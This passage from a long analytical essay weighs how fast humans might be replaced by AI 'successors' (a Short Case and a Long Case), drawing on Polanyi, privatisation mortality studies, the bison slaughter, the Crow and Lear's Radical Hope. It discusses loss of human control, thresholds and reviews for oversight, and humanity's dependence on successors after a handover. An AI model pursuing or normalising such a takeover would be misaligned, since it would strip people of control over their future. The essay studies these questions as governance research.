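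A record is of little use if nobody has to act on it, so it helps to agree on thresholds in advance. People might decide, for example, that when successors hold a quarter of all judgeships, there will be no further appointments until humans have voted. Such a rule turns a slow trend into a yes-or-no event, and participants in Liu's experiments paid more attention to change displayed that way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control in armed forces may decline too subtly to detect before authority has gone, and recommends tracking it over time. Nobody knows where the real danger points lie, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding them as an open research problem. But a threshold can be useful without marking the exact point where harm begins, just as the self-torturer can benefit from any reasonable stopping point chosen beforehand.

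Thresholds also work better in a slow transition. Suppose a two-year review begins when successors hold 25 per cent of judgeships, and appointments continue during the review. By the time it ended, successors would hold 45 per cent of judgeships in the Short Case and less than 26 per cent in the Long Case. An automatic freeze on appointments would remove most of that difference, but a freeze is harder to enforce when change is fast.

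Scheduled reviews can catch problems that no threshold anticipated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires people to sense what is happening, decide what to do and then intervene. A review that only publishes findings helps with sensing but not with the other two. Reviewers will also have adapted along with everyone else, so they would need testimony from people who remember the start, and perhaps members from communities that have changed less. Requiring a positive vote before each new step would also help, because the process would then stop if people were indifferent.

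Competition threatens all these safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value people give up by following a restriction, the stronger their incentive to get around it, and a country that stops at its threshold may lose ground to one that carries on. Countries would therefore have to agree on thresholds before any country had much to gain by ignoring them.

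## Historical evidence on rapid economic and social change

Governments have often tried to slow changes they couldn't stop. In Tudor England, landlords fenced off common land and turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture, because wool paid better than grain. Many villagers lost their homes and work because of these *enclosures*. The Crown repeatedly passed laws against enclosure, but it continued, and nineteenth-century historians concluded that the laws had been useless.

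The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that a law that fails to stop a change may still slow it down, and that the rate of change is "often of no less importance than the direction". He accepted that enclosure was economic progress, since English wool led to a cloth industry and eventually to the cotton mills. But the people it drove off the land needed time to find another living, and whether it ruined them depended on how fast it came compared with how fast they could adjust. Polanyi credited the Crown with slowing enclosure enough for people to adjust.

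A small calculation shows what this condition implies. Suppose a change will cost $N$ people their livelihoods, spread evenly over $T$ years, and that at most $a$ people a year can find new ones. The number still without a livelihood when the change ends is

$$B = \max(0,\; N - aT)$$

If $N$ is 100,000 and $a$ is 5,000, a change that takes ten years leaves 50,000 people stranded, while one that takes twenty years leaves none. Stretching it to three hundred years brings no further benefit. So Polanyi's condition supports slowing a change until people can keep up with it, but not the stronger claim that slower is always better. Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* also reads the argument as a model of relative rates, and points out that slowing economic change has drawbacks that Polanyi's admirers often ignore.

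Polanyi measured neither rate. The main evidence that the laws worked is that England came through the enclosures without grave damage, but it might have done so without the laws. Some details in the book suggest the laws were weak. A landlord could sometimes escape the penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field of pasture, and the reformer John Hales complained that enclosers packed juries with their own servants. A real test would compare similar people who went through a similar change at different speeds.

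### Privatisation after communism

The end of communism in Europe allows a rough comparison of fast and slow change, because some governments sold off state industry much faster than others. In a foreword to Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation*, the economist Joseph Stiglitz applies the book's argument to Russia, where the economy shrank by almost half and the share of people in poverty rose from 2 per cent to nearly 50. Stiglitz blames reformers who freed markets before the state had built the laws and institutions they need.

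Many Russian men also died early in those years. Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, compared death rates among working-age men across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it privatised at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years. Such programmes were associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in deaths and a 56 per cent rise in unemployment. A news summary, KHPG's *Privatisation raised death rate*, put the death toll at up to a million men.

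The link was weaker in countries where more people belonged to a social organisation. Where over 45 per cent did, the estimated rise in deaths was only 3.4 per cent and not statistically significant. This fits the idea that people cope better with fast change when they have others to rely on. But the margin of error ran from a fall of 5.4 per cent to a rise of 12.3 per cent, so the result doesn't show that these countries avoided a rise in deaths.

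Other researchers soon disputed the main finding. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that it did not support the claim. The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach found that the correlation did not hold when they recalculated which countries had privatised and when, allowed a short delay before a policy could affect deaths, or let each country follow its own trend. Trends matter because deaths among Russian men had fallen during Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol in the 1980s and were rising again before privatisation began. Earle and Gehlbach also found no sign that deaths rose more in the Russian regions that privatised more.

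Comparing towns within Russia avoids some of these problems. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) studied towns that depended on a single large employer. These firms often provided housing and healthcare as well as jobs, so a town could lose all three together, as *Hazardous alcohol consumption in slow- and fast-privatized Russian industrial towns* explains. The study protocol, *Mortality in Transition*, describes how the researchers matched ten fast-privatised towns with ten slow ones. The state sold at least 90 per cent of its shares within two consecutive years in a fast town, and less than half in any such period in a slow one. Interviewers asked residents about the lives and deaths of their parents, siblings and partners. After adjusting for age, smoking, drinking and social position, Azarova and colleagues estimated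 that mortality among working-age men was 13 per cent higher in the fast towns than in the slow towns, with a confidence interval of 1 to 26 per cent.

This is better evidence about speed, because all twenty towns were in the same country and lived through the same collapse. But officials may have sold failing firms first, and matching can only allow for recorded differences. The definition of a slow town also doesn't fully separate slow from partial privatisation, since a town where the state permanently kept most of its shares would count as slow.

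### The slaughter of the bison

The destruction of the North American bison allows a comparison over much longer periods. The peoples of the Great Plains had hunted bison for at least 10,000 years, and used the hides for clothing and shelter and the bones for tools. From the early eighteenth century the herds shrank gradually over much of their range, as hunting increased and settlers' cattle competed for food. In 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a way to turn bison hides into commercial leather. Hunters came to the plains in large numbers, and in 1875 alone traders shipped about a million hides to England and France. By 1883 the last of the great herds was gone.

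So some nations lost the bison over more than a century, and others lost them in less than twenty years. Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2019), in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, used this difference to measure speed. They started from a map that the naturalist William Hornaday published in 1889, which marks where bison lived in 1730, 1870 and 1889, and laid it over maps of each nation's ancestral territory. If $s_t$ is the share of a nation's territory that had bison in year $t$, then

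$$\text{gradual loss} = s_{1730} - s_{1870}, \qquad \text{rapid loss} = s_{1870} - s_{1889}$$

A nation that had bison on all its land in 1730, on 30 per cent of it in 1870 and on none in 1889 would score 0.7 for gradual loss and 0.3 for rapid loss. The most direct test included only nations whose land had overlapped the bison's 1730 range by at least 60 per cent.

They compared these nations on height, child survival and income. Hungry children grow less, so height is a rough record of how well people ate when young, and a team led by the anthropologist Franz Boas had measured about 15,000 Native Americans between 1888 and 1903. Census takers in 1900 and 1910 asked mothers how many of their children were still alive. The long-run measure was income per person on reservations in 2000, which averaged about $10,500. The table gives the estimated difference between losing all the bison in the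 slaughter and losing none of them that way.

| Outcome | Fewer controls | More controls |
|---|---|---|
| Men's height | 5.5 cm greater decline | 4.6 cm greater decline (not significant) |
| Children surviving | 7.9 percentage points fewer | 5.9 percentage points fewer (borderline) |
| Income per person, 2000 | $2,677 lower | $1,551 lower (not significant) |

All the estimates are in the same direction, and all shrink as the comparison gets stricter. The second height estimate adjusts for railways and wars and excludes people under five or over thirty-five. Another version put the difference at more than 9 cm, but the size depends on how one classifies subgroups of the Sioux and Ojibway. For Canada, Feir and colleagues found no large income gap between peoples who lost the bison quickly and those who lost it slowly, perhaps because the speed of the loss varied too little there to detect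 one.

Losing the bison gradually seems to have spared children's lives but not fully protected later incomes. Among mothers in nations that lost the herds rapidly, the share of children who survived was about 10 percentage points lower than in nations that had never depended on bison. In nations that lost the herds gradually, it was 1 to 3 points lower, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Before adjusting for other differences, income per person in 2000 was about $1,600 lower on the reservations of gradual-loss nations than on those of nations that had never depended on bison. On the reservations of rapid-loss nations, it was about $3,800 lower.

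Speed wasn't the only difference between the two groups. Herds were thinner in the woodlands than on the high plains, and woodland peoples also hunted deer and hares. Nations that lost the bison slowly may therefore have depended on them less to begin with. A map also can't show how much a nation depended on bison. The Mandan lived among dense herds in what is now North Dakota, but they mostly farmed and traded for bison meat. Judged by the map alone, they would be classed as highly reliant on bison and as having lost them all at once. An alternative measure based on anthropologists' accounts gave a similar pattern for height, which eases the concern about the map more than the concern that the two groups differed in dependence from the start.

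*The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones 2023), the journal version of the research, no longer relies on the comparison between fast and slow losses. Its main analysis compares nations that relied on bison and were exposed to the slaughter with nations that never relied on them. Before the slaughter, people in the exposed nations were about 2.7 cm taller, but those born afterwards lost nearly all of that advantage. Among mothers born after the slaughter began, the share of children who survived was 15.5 percentage points lower. Incomes in the exposed nations have been about 25 per cent lower on average since 1945, with no sign of catching up. These results are strong evidence that losing the bison did lasting harm, but much weaker evidence about the effect of speed, because the comparison nations had no bison economy to lose, quickly or slowly.

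Both versions also examine why some nations recovered better than others that lost the herds just as fast. The nations that recovered better had more ways to adjust, which bears on the other half of Polanyi's condition. American officials restricted movement off reservations well into the twentieth century and pushed people towards growing crops. Raising cattle would have suited many former hunters better, but it was hard to start without capital. In the 2019 analysis, earlier experience of farming offset up to 90 per cent of the long-run income loss from the rapid slaughter, though at first it did little to protect children's growth or survival. In the later analysis, nations closer to a bank in 1870 were more likely to move into industry and had higher incomes more than a century afterwards.

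The slaughter was also partly government policy. The government did not enforce treaties that had promised several nations the exclusive right to hunt the herds. Many army commanders thought that Native Americans would never settle on reservations while they could still hunt bison, and generals encouraged their troops to shoot the animals. Some of the harm must have come from this coercion. The Crow, a people of the northern plains, also lost much that height and income cannot measure.

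### The people already in the job

Few changes destroy a whole people's livelihood. More often, a change affects certain workers while the rest of the economy carries on, and economists can then study what happens to those workers and to the people who come after them.

The surge of Chinese exports to the United States in the 1990s and 2000s is a well-studied example. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American local labour markets whose industries faced different amounts of Chinese competition. To exclude causes that began in the United States, they predicted each area's exposure from China's exports to other rich countries. In 2013 they attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to this competition. The surge levelled off around 2010, but in 2021 they reported that the hardest-hit areas still had lower employment rates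 almost a decade after that.

In a 2025 paper with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, they followed individual workers as well as places. They found that the total number of jobs in the exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, but the people who took the new jobs, mostly in services such as healthcare and retail, were largely young adults and immigrants. Former factory workers rarely moved away or switched into the growing industries, and they never fully recovered their lost earnings.

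James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found something similar in an earlier wave of automation. Operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in over half its telephone network, and a city's operators could lose most of their work when its exchange changed over. Because cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare those that had automated with those that hadn't yet. Young women who came of age after the change were just as likely to have a job as before, because secretarial and restaurant work grew. But women who were already operators were more likely to have left paid work or to be in lower-paid occupations ten years later.

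The trade research mainly compares large shocks with small ones, and the telephone research compares places before and after an abrupt change, so neither compares a fast version of a change with a slow one. But both suggest that a society adjusts largely because new people arrive, so the rate at which workers retire gives a rough estimate of Polanyi's rate of adjustment. If a working life lasts forty years, retirement opens about 2.5 per cent of jobs each year. In the Short Case successors need 10 per cent of posts a year, so they must displace people in mid-career. In the Long Case they need a third of 1 per cent, and at the start retirement would open seven times as many posts as they take. A forty-year handover could in principle displace no one, but it would leave hardly any openings for the young.

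### East Germany and early industrial Britain

East Germany changed faster than Russia did. It adopted the West German currency in July 1990, and a government agency had sold or closed most of its state firms by the end of 1994. About a third of its jobs disappeared within a few years. Its experience suggests that speed alone does not cause large numbers of deaths. The death rate among East German men rose briefly around 1990, but life expectancy then climbed quickly and much of the gap with the West closed.

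East Germans had help that Russians lacked. The West extended its pensions, unemployment insurance and health system to them, and paid for this with annual transfers worth several per cent of its output. Working courts and a civil service were ready to take over. East Germans could move west for work, and in March 1990 they had voted for parties that promised quick unification. Even so, unemployment stayed high for many years, and births fell from about 199,000 in 1989 to about 80,000 in 1993, although nobody had ordered people to have fewer children. Births later recovered somewhat, but the fall shows that sudden change can sharply reduce people's willingness to start families even when it doesn't shorten their lives.

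The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that during Britain's early industrialisation, between 1800 and 1840, output per worker rose by 37 per cent while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Allen calls this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. In Allen's account, wages began to keep pace with output only around the middle of the century. Other historians, notably Gregory Clark, estimate faster wage growth, so the length and depth of the pause remain in dispute.

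Polanyi describes the same period as an avalanche, which fits the experience of hand-loom weavers. But for the economy as a whole, growth of 37 per cent in forty years is only about 0.8 per cent a year. Someone who started work at fifteen in 1800 would have been fifty-five in 1840 and would have gained little. Most workers had no vote and no legal way to claim a larger share, so the slow pace did little to help them. If nobody has to compensate the losers, the harm from a slow transition can last for a whole working life, or several.

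### Separating speed from force and neglect

Fast changes in history have often also been forced on people, have reached deep into their lives, and have left them without compensation. Any of these could explain the harm. Suppose speed does no damage at all, but being forced into a change does 10 units of damage on some scale. If 80 per cent of fast changes are forced and only 20 per cent of slow ones are, the average gap between them is

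$$0 + 10 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 6$$

Fast changes would look 6 units worse, even though slowing them down would help nobody unless it also made them less coercive. The bison study is especially open to this problem of mistaking the effects of coercion for those of speed. Much of the gradual loss of bison happened before officials confined the Plains nations to reservations, but the nations that suffered the rapid loss were deprived of their food and their freedom to move at about the same time.

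The obvious remedy is to compare only changes that were equally coercive and equally well compensated. Holding coercion constant is right if a separate cause, such as conquest, produced both the coercion and the speed. Compensation is more complicated, because people can go uncompensated as a result of the speed itself. A government needs time to set up unemployment insurance or retrain workers, and law-making tends to lag behind events. In that case, researchers who hold compensation constant leave out part of the harm that speed causes. They estimate only the effect that speed has apart from compensation, but policymakers usually want to know everything that will happen if the change comes faster.

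Reformers also sometimes hurry to avoid having to get consent, because they expect to lose the argument if opponents have time to organise. Some of the Russian privatisers said openly that they wanted to make a return to communism impossible. In such cases a slower process would also have been less coercive. But slow change can happen without consent too, as it did when English villagers lost their commons over several generations.

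The ideal evidence would come from places that made the same change with the same help, but at speeds set by chance. The Russian towns come closest, and they suggest that speed had a modest effect, though the confidence interval nearly includes zero. East Germany is only one case, and it had an unusually rich neighbour, but it is enough to refute the claim that rapid change always shortens lives.

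### When no later generation recovers

In all these cases, people and their children had to live on afterwards, so the cases are only a partial guide to a transition that ends in replacement. They can lead us to overestimate or underestimate how much speed would matter in such a transition.

Historical totals could overestimate the harm in the Short Case. Much of the damage from the slaughter of the bison was lower income for people born generations later. In the Short Case the last human dies in year 110, so harm has little time to pass down through human families. Hunger and untreated illness would also be easy to prevent if the successors were rich and willing to share.

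But history could also make a fast replacement look too gentle, because much of the recovery came from newcomers. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automation did not reduce young women's employment, but this result depended on new groups of young women entering the workforce. In the Short Case, no humans are born after year 10. Courts, hospitals and businesses might soon run better than ever with successors in charge, and an economist who measured only total output would record a quick recovery. The humans would be like the former switchboard operators, but with no later generation of their own to do better. In the Long Case, children could grow up expecting the world they would enter.

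The evidence also doesn't cover very long transitions. The Russian study compares changes that took two years with changes that took several, and the bison study compares less than twenty years with about 140. A history of privatisation or trade may support spreading a handover over decades instead of years, but it gives no reason to prefer three centuries to one.

Compensation could also fail. East Germans received their pensions from a state where they could vote and where other citizens saw them as compatriots. People in the Short Case would have no such influence over the successors after the handover.

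## The Crow and the end of a way of life

When the bison disappeared, the Crow lost most of their old life within a generation, and one of their chiefs left an account of the loss that philosophers still argue about.

### From the last bison to the reservation

Crow life centred on hunting bison and fighting rival peoples for the land where the bison lived. War concerned everyone. Girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits, and women gained honour from their husbands' deeds.

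The losses began well before the herds disappeared. According to the Montana Office of Public Instruction's timeline of Crow history (2017), smallpox cut the population from about 10,000 in 1830 to about 2,000 by mid-century. An 1851 treaty recognised 38 million acres as Crow territory. A second treaty in 1868 reduced this to 8 million, and by 1904 the reservation had shrunk to its present 2.3 million acres, about 6 per cent of the 1851 area. The Crow were also in danger from stronger neighbours, above all the Sioux, so they allied themselves with the United States and served as army scouts.

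With the great herds gone, the government moved its agency to the present site on the reservation in 1884. Officials banned war between tribes, and a young man who took a neighbour's horses now had to answer to the police. Parents who kept their children out of the government boarding school risked losing their food rations.

Plenty Coups, born around 1848, lived through all of this. In the late 1920s he told his life story to Frank Linderman, a white writer. He talked freely about his youth but would say almost nothing about the reservation years. "When the buffalo went away the hearts of my people fell to the ground," he explained, and they could not lift them up again. "After this nothing happened."

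Taken literally, this is false. Plenty Coups farmed, led his people, and travelled to Washington in 1885 and 1900 to press their demands. The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear wrote *Radical Hope* (2006) to work out what the chief might have meant if he was saying something true.

### Acts that nobody can perform any more

A *coup* was a recognised feat of bravery, such as striking an enemy fighter with a stick, taking his weapons while he was still alive, or stealing a horse tied up in his camp. A warrior could also plant his coup-stick in the ground in front of the enemy, and then had to hold that spot or die. Lear thinks the custom suited a nomadic people, who had no fixed borders and had to make rivals respect their claim to the animals around them.

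A Crow warrior who planted his coup stick and died had failed, but everyone understood what he had tried to do. On the reservation, a man who planted the same stick would not have been counting coup, because he had no enemy to face and no boundary to defend. Lear compares this to ordering a buffalo burger. A customer can still place the order when the restaurant has run out of buffalo, but nothing anyone says can count as ordering once restaurants have ceased to exist.

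Lear uses *cultural devastation* to mean the collapse of the practices that gave meaning to a people's ideas of a good life. It differs from defeat, since the Crow knew what it would mean for the Sioux to conquer them. It also differs from unhappiness. Lear explained this second difference with the example of marriage in a 2008 seminar, summarised in *Spring, Week 5 Meeting*. A person may no longer understand why they married their spouse, or may stop seeing any point in marriage, and both are facts about that person's mind. But if the rulers of a future city abolished all private intimacy, two people could remember exactly what marriage was and still be unable to marry, because their world had changed, regardless of how they felt about it.

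Everyday reasoning survived on the reservation. Baker (2008) points out in *Vulnerabilities of Morality* that Lear accepts a Crow could still work out how to find food or whether to send a child to school. But even cooking a meal had once mattered as preparation for hunting or fighting, and everyday tasks no longer served any idea of a good life that people could live by. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman who raised children on the reservation, told Linderman, "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand."

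Lear admits in Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective* that he doesn't know what Plenty Coups meant. Plenty Coups may just have seen no reason to go over painful years with a man who had watched them happen. In the longer passage that Chokr quotes in a 2007 review of the book, he adds, "you know that part of my life as well as I do." Cultural devastation could still be a real possibility if so, but one remark in a translated interview is weak evidence of how the Crow in general experienced it.

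### The dream, radical hope and courage

When Plenty Coups was nine or ten, he went into the mountains to seek a vision, as Crow boys normally did. He dreamed that the buffalo vanished into a hole and that spotted buffalo, which were cattle, came out. In the dream, a storm then flattened a forest and left only one tree standing. It held the lodge of the Chickadee, a small bird that survives by listening to others and learning from their successes and mistakes. The elders concluded that the buffalo would go and white people would take over the country, but that the Crow might keep their land if they listened as the Chickadee does. The surviving account dates from about seventy years later, so hindsight may have made the prophecy more precise.

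Lear calls the attitude Plenty Coups drew from this dream *radical hope*, which is hope for a good that the hoper does not yet have the concepts to describe. Someone who hopes the bison will return knows what they are hoping for. Plenty Coups expected the bison to stay away and the old standards of honour to lapse, but he hoped the Crow would find some way to live well again as Crow.

The Crow already looked to visions for guidance and respected the chickadee, so Plenty Coups could use his dream to present farming and schooling as following a Crow ideal. He urged young people to get an education so that white people could not use superior knowledge to oppress them.

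Courage had to change as well. For a warrior, it had meant holding his ground beside his stick. Lear describes a broader kind that doesn't depend on a battlefield. It means facing the situation clearly and acting well without knowing what a good outcome would be. Following Aristotle, he places it between the cowardice of refusing to face what is happening and the rashness of an emotionally satisfying last stand.

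The philosopher Charles Taylor, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 2007, doubts that people can sustain such hope without faith in something, whether God, history or human resilience. Plenty Coups had such faith. Webb (2025), in *Radical hope and anti-anti-utopianism in the post-apocalyptic academy*, warns that merely believing something good will emerge looks unnervingly like wishful thinking. Lear answers that hope must be accompanied by attention to the facts and practical steps. He contrasts Plenty Coups with the Sioux leader Sitting Bull, who supported the Ghost Dance, a religious movement whose followers danced to remove the whites and bring back the buffalo.

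### Impossible or unintelligible

Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, argues that Lear fails to distinguish a way of life becoming impossible from its becoming unintelligible. If the person you love dies, your life with them becomes impossible, but you still understand why you wanted it and would want them back. If you fall out of love, you may find it incomprehensible that you ever loved them. Dreyfus thinks both restaurant examples describe impossibility, because a customer could miss restaurants just as easily as buffalo burgers. Ordering a buffalo burger would become unintelligible only if the customer became the sort of vegetarian who cannot imagine anyone wanting one.

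*Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (Lear, 2009) replies that people tend to overlook failures of practical intelligibility because they think about the problem theoretically. The Crow could still explain what a coup was, but they could not use the idea to decide what to do next. This answers the charge of confusion, since an idea can lose its practical use while people still admire the life it belonged to. But Dreyfus identifies a further kind of loss, in which the admiration disappears too.

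Later events suggest that the Crow still valued the old life. Joseph Medicine Crow, who was born on the reservation in 1913, fulfilled the traditional requirements for a war chief during the Second World War. He touched and disarmed a German soldier, led a successful war party and drove off fifty horses from an SS camp. His nephew counted coups in Vietnam but captured two elephants instead of a horse, and Crow elders ruled that elephants did not qualify. The role of war chief therefore still had definite rules, and a Crow could fulfill them in a suitable war.

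A fast transition is more likely to cause the kind of loss that resembles a death, while a slow one is more likely to cause the kind that resembles falling out of love. People in the Short Case might badly want human courts and schools back. By the end of the Long Case, a court run by humans might seem as strange as trial by combat does now.

### Does praising adaptation excuse those who forced it?

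Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government, and Webb notes that critics have continued to call Plenty Coups a collaborator. The theologians Stanley Hauerwas and David Toole, reviewing the book in The Christian Century, describe Lear's insights as "unwittingly parasitic upon genocide". They object that Lear uses the Crow to advise modern America on how to survive a loss of purpose, even though American culture destroyed the Crow way of life.

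Lear says both chiefs deserve respect, and he allows that someone might object that people who hope in this way fail to face the evil done to the Crow. But praising how people responded to a wrong does not make the wrong smaller, just as admiring a patient's courage does not excuse the driver who ran them over. The objection has more force against anyone who plans a change and counts on people to cope with it. Taylor notes that modern societies prize the ability to reinvent oneself, which makes it easy to believe that a culture's death does its victims a favour.

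Judging the policy by its results is also risky. Lear thinks the Crow arguably did better by cooperating than they would have with any other strategy. But the Cherokee fought alongside Andrew Jackson in 1814, adopted a written constitution and won a case in the Supreme Court, and the government still drove them from their land. Cooperation worked only where the stronger side chose to honour enough of the bargain, and people being replaced would depend on their successors in the same way.

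Chokr asks whether the Crow survived only by ceasing to be Crow. The Crow are best placed to answer. The Crow curator Nina Sanders organised an exhibition at Chicago's Field Museum after a year of struggle over how to present it, and a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear, who was there, said that Plenty Coups could never have imagined this use of the phrase, and that it had taken a hundred years.

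### What more time would have changed

According to Plenty Coups, the dream warned the Crow about twenty-five years before they lost the herds. They used that time to choose their allies and hold on to some land, but nobody worked out what a coup would be without war, and perhaps nobody could have.

A slower decline of the bison would have spared the Crow hunger. It would have done less to protect the custom of counting coups, since officials could ban war in a day. The custom might have changed more easily if new kinds of feat had emerged while many old warriors were still alive to judge them. That would have required both time and the freedom to experiment.

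More time might also have allowed people to grieve in advance, which the psychiatrist Erich Lindemann called *anticipatory grief* in 1944. He reported that some people mourned relatives at war so thoroughly that they had let go of them before the relatives came home, and mentioned a returning soldier whose wife no longer loved him. This suggests that early mourning could make people give up something they might have kept.

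Grieving early does not reliably make a loss easier, either. A 2016 review by Mette Kjærgaard Nielsen and colleagues found that people caring for dying relatives tended to fare worse after the death if they had grieved severely beforehand or felt unprepared. The severe early grief may have been a sign of vulnerability rather than a cause of later trouble. Still, the findings give more support to using the time to prepare than to mourning early.

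In a 2018 article on what they call *ecological grief*, Ashlee Cunsolo and Neville Ellis drew on interviews with Inuit in northern Labrador, where sea ice has become less reliable, and with farmers in Western Australia's drying wheat country. People grieved for places that had already changed, for knowledge of the land that no longer worked, and for losses they expected. An elder's skill at reading the ice is a little like a warrior's skill with a coup-stick, because both can become useless within the person's lifetime. The interviews show that slow change can cause years of grief with no funeral to mark it, but not whether a quicker loss would have hurt more.

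### Continuity or control

A comparison of Indigenous communities in Canada comes closer to measuring what protects people after such a loss. In *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), Chandler and Lalonde began from the idea that people must see themselves as the same person over time to care about their own future. They reasoned that radical personal and cultural change puts this sense of continuity at risk, and examined youth suicide between 1987 and 1992 in British Columbia's 196 First Nations communities.

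They recorded which of six steps each community had taken: pursuing land claims; gaining self-government; securing control or provision of schooling, of health care, and of police and fire services; and setting up buildings for cultural activities. Each step was associated with a lower youth suicide rate, and communities that had taken more steps had lower rates. The pattern appeared again in data for 1993 to 2000.

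The variation between communities was enormous. Chandler and Lalonde report that some had rates 800 times the national average, while more than half had had no youth suicides at all in the previous five years. Small numbers explain part of this. Suppose every community had fifty young people and the same high annual risk of 100 suicides per 100,000. The expected number in each community over five years would be 0.25, and the chance of none would be

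$$e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78$$

So about 78 per cent of communities would have no suicides even if all were equally dangerous places to grow up. The link with the six steps is therefore more informative than the number of communities without a death.

That link may not be causal. A community with less poverty and conflict might find it easier both to win control of its services and to keep its young people safe. Community averages also can't show whether the young people who died were the ones cut off from their culture. *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents* (2022) found that children whose parents said they valued their cultural identity were no less likely than other children to harm themselves.

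Most of the six steps are about power. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* (2014) makes this point and suggests that Chandler and Lalonde may have measured self-determination as well as continuity. None of the steps measures how fast a community lost its old life. The results therefore give some support for letting people control a change, but no direct support for making it slower. Slowness might still help people gain control, but a slow change run by outsiders would lack the control that Chandler and Lalonde associate with lower suicide rates.

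### Merit and machines

*On Preservation*, an editorial in *The Point*, where Lear once served on the editorial board, applies his ideas to AI. It treats merit as the modern counterpart of counting coups, because people use merit to decide what deserves honour. People have always argued about who has merit, but the editors think language models threaten the idea itself by blurring the line between a person's own work and a machine's. If children grow up with machines offering to do every task, doing the work oneself could become a hobby, like using a typewriter. Love letters raise the same problem if nobody can explain why it matters who wrote them.

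Chess gives some reason to doubt that merit is so fragile. People still admire chess champions even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but tournaments have to forbid players from consulting computers. This example supports the editors' fears less than it supports their advice, which is to insist that humans make certain decisions and to protect places where people read, write and argue without AI. Chess is a game, though, and an employer who needs a report has less reason to care who wrote it.

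Taylor's review suggests another difference. A violinist whose profession disappeared could still be a parent, a churchgoer or a political activist, but almost everything in Crow life depended on hunting and war. Losing merit in one field would be a smaller loss than the Crow's. The editors' case is stronger if AI weakens merit, expertise and honest deliberation together, because people would then have fewer other ideals to live by.

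Unlike Lear, the editors want people to preserve their concepts while they can, rather than rely on similar ones returning in the distant future. Lear's account of practical intelligibility explains why an archive would not be enough. Linderman's book preserved a description of counting coups, but reviving the practice took people willing to risk something and others entitled to judge them.

### When no later generation can take up the hope

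The comparison with the Crow works best for a transformation, in which people or their descendants live on under new conditions and can find new uses for old ideas. It also fits the early years of a replacement. In the Short Case, the last human child grows up before year 30. After that, people would still know what it was to raise a human child, but nobody could do it. In the Long Case, some people could still raise children until well after year 300, though their number would keep falling.

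The analogy with the Crow fails once humanity has been completely replaced. The Point's editors note that some people see the end of Crow culture as one of the losses that come with progress, but that for enthusiasts of a posthuman future, humanity itself is the tribe to be sacrificed. Plenty Coups hoped that later Crow would flourish as Crow, and Medicine Crow and Sanders could fulfil that hope because there were still Crow people. The last humans could hope that their successors would live well, or even carry on human ideals, but not that humans would ever recover.

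They might also hope that someone would mourn them. In an essay quoted by The Point, Lear wrote that "Being remembered, mourned, honored is a persisting good." Successors who cared about humanity could provide this, and some might regard themselves as its heirs. It would be harder to tell whether they were carrying on human ideals or only copying the gestures. Crow elders could turn down the elephants, and a Crow leader could recognise an exhibition as a coup. Humans could judge their successors in a similar way only while some humans were alive and the successors were willing to listen.

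They would have until year 400 to do this in the Long Case and until year 110 in the Short Case. It took the Crow about sixty years to see a war chief again and more than a century to count an exhibition as a coup. Even the Short Case might therefore be long enough for some ideals to take root among the successors. But the only humans left to judge by then would be a few very old people who had never raised a child or run a court.

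## How fast institutions adapt to new technology

Legislatures, regulators and schools keep dated records, so it is easier to check how long they take to respond to a new technology than how long people take to grieve or change their ideals.

Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, argue that science and technology have sped up in recent decades while legal and ethical oversight has slowed. They call this gap the *pacing problem*. It resembles the gap Polanyi described between the rate of change and the rate of adjustment. Slowing the technology would not help with every obstacle to oversight. Rejeski (2011), in a chapter of the same book, treats the mismatch in speed as one of several difficulties for governments, along with developments too novel to predict and hard problems that get too little funding.

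### What slower change can and cannot fix

Suppose lawmakers need $L$ years to respond to a new development, and a handover proceeds at a steady pace over $T$ years. A fraction $L/T$ of the handover then happens between the day they start work and the day their law takes effect. If $L$ is five years, that fraction is half in the Short Case and less than 2 per cent in the Long Case.

This assumes the lag stays at five years. Legislators with three centuries ahead of them may feel little urgency. If their lag also grew thirtyfold, to 150 years, their laws would be just as out of date. A later start date by itself changes neither $L$ nor $T$.

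David Collingridge described a different problem, known as *Collingridge's dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but could not have predicted the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into economic life. These steps also make the technology hard to remove.

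Slower change therefore helps with some harms and not others. If a harm shows up once a tenth of the population uses something, a tenth will be using it at that moment whether it spread in a year or a century. But some harms take a fixed time to appear, like a cancer that develops twenty years after exposure. If a harm takes $h$ years to appear, the share of the handover already complete by then is

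$$\min\left(1, \frac{h}{T}\right)$$

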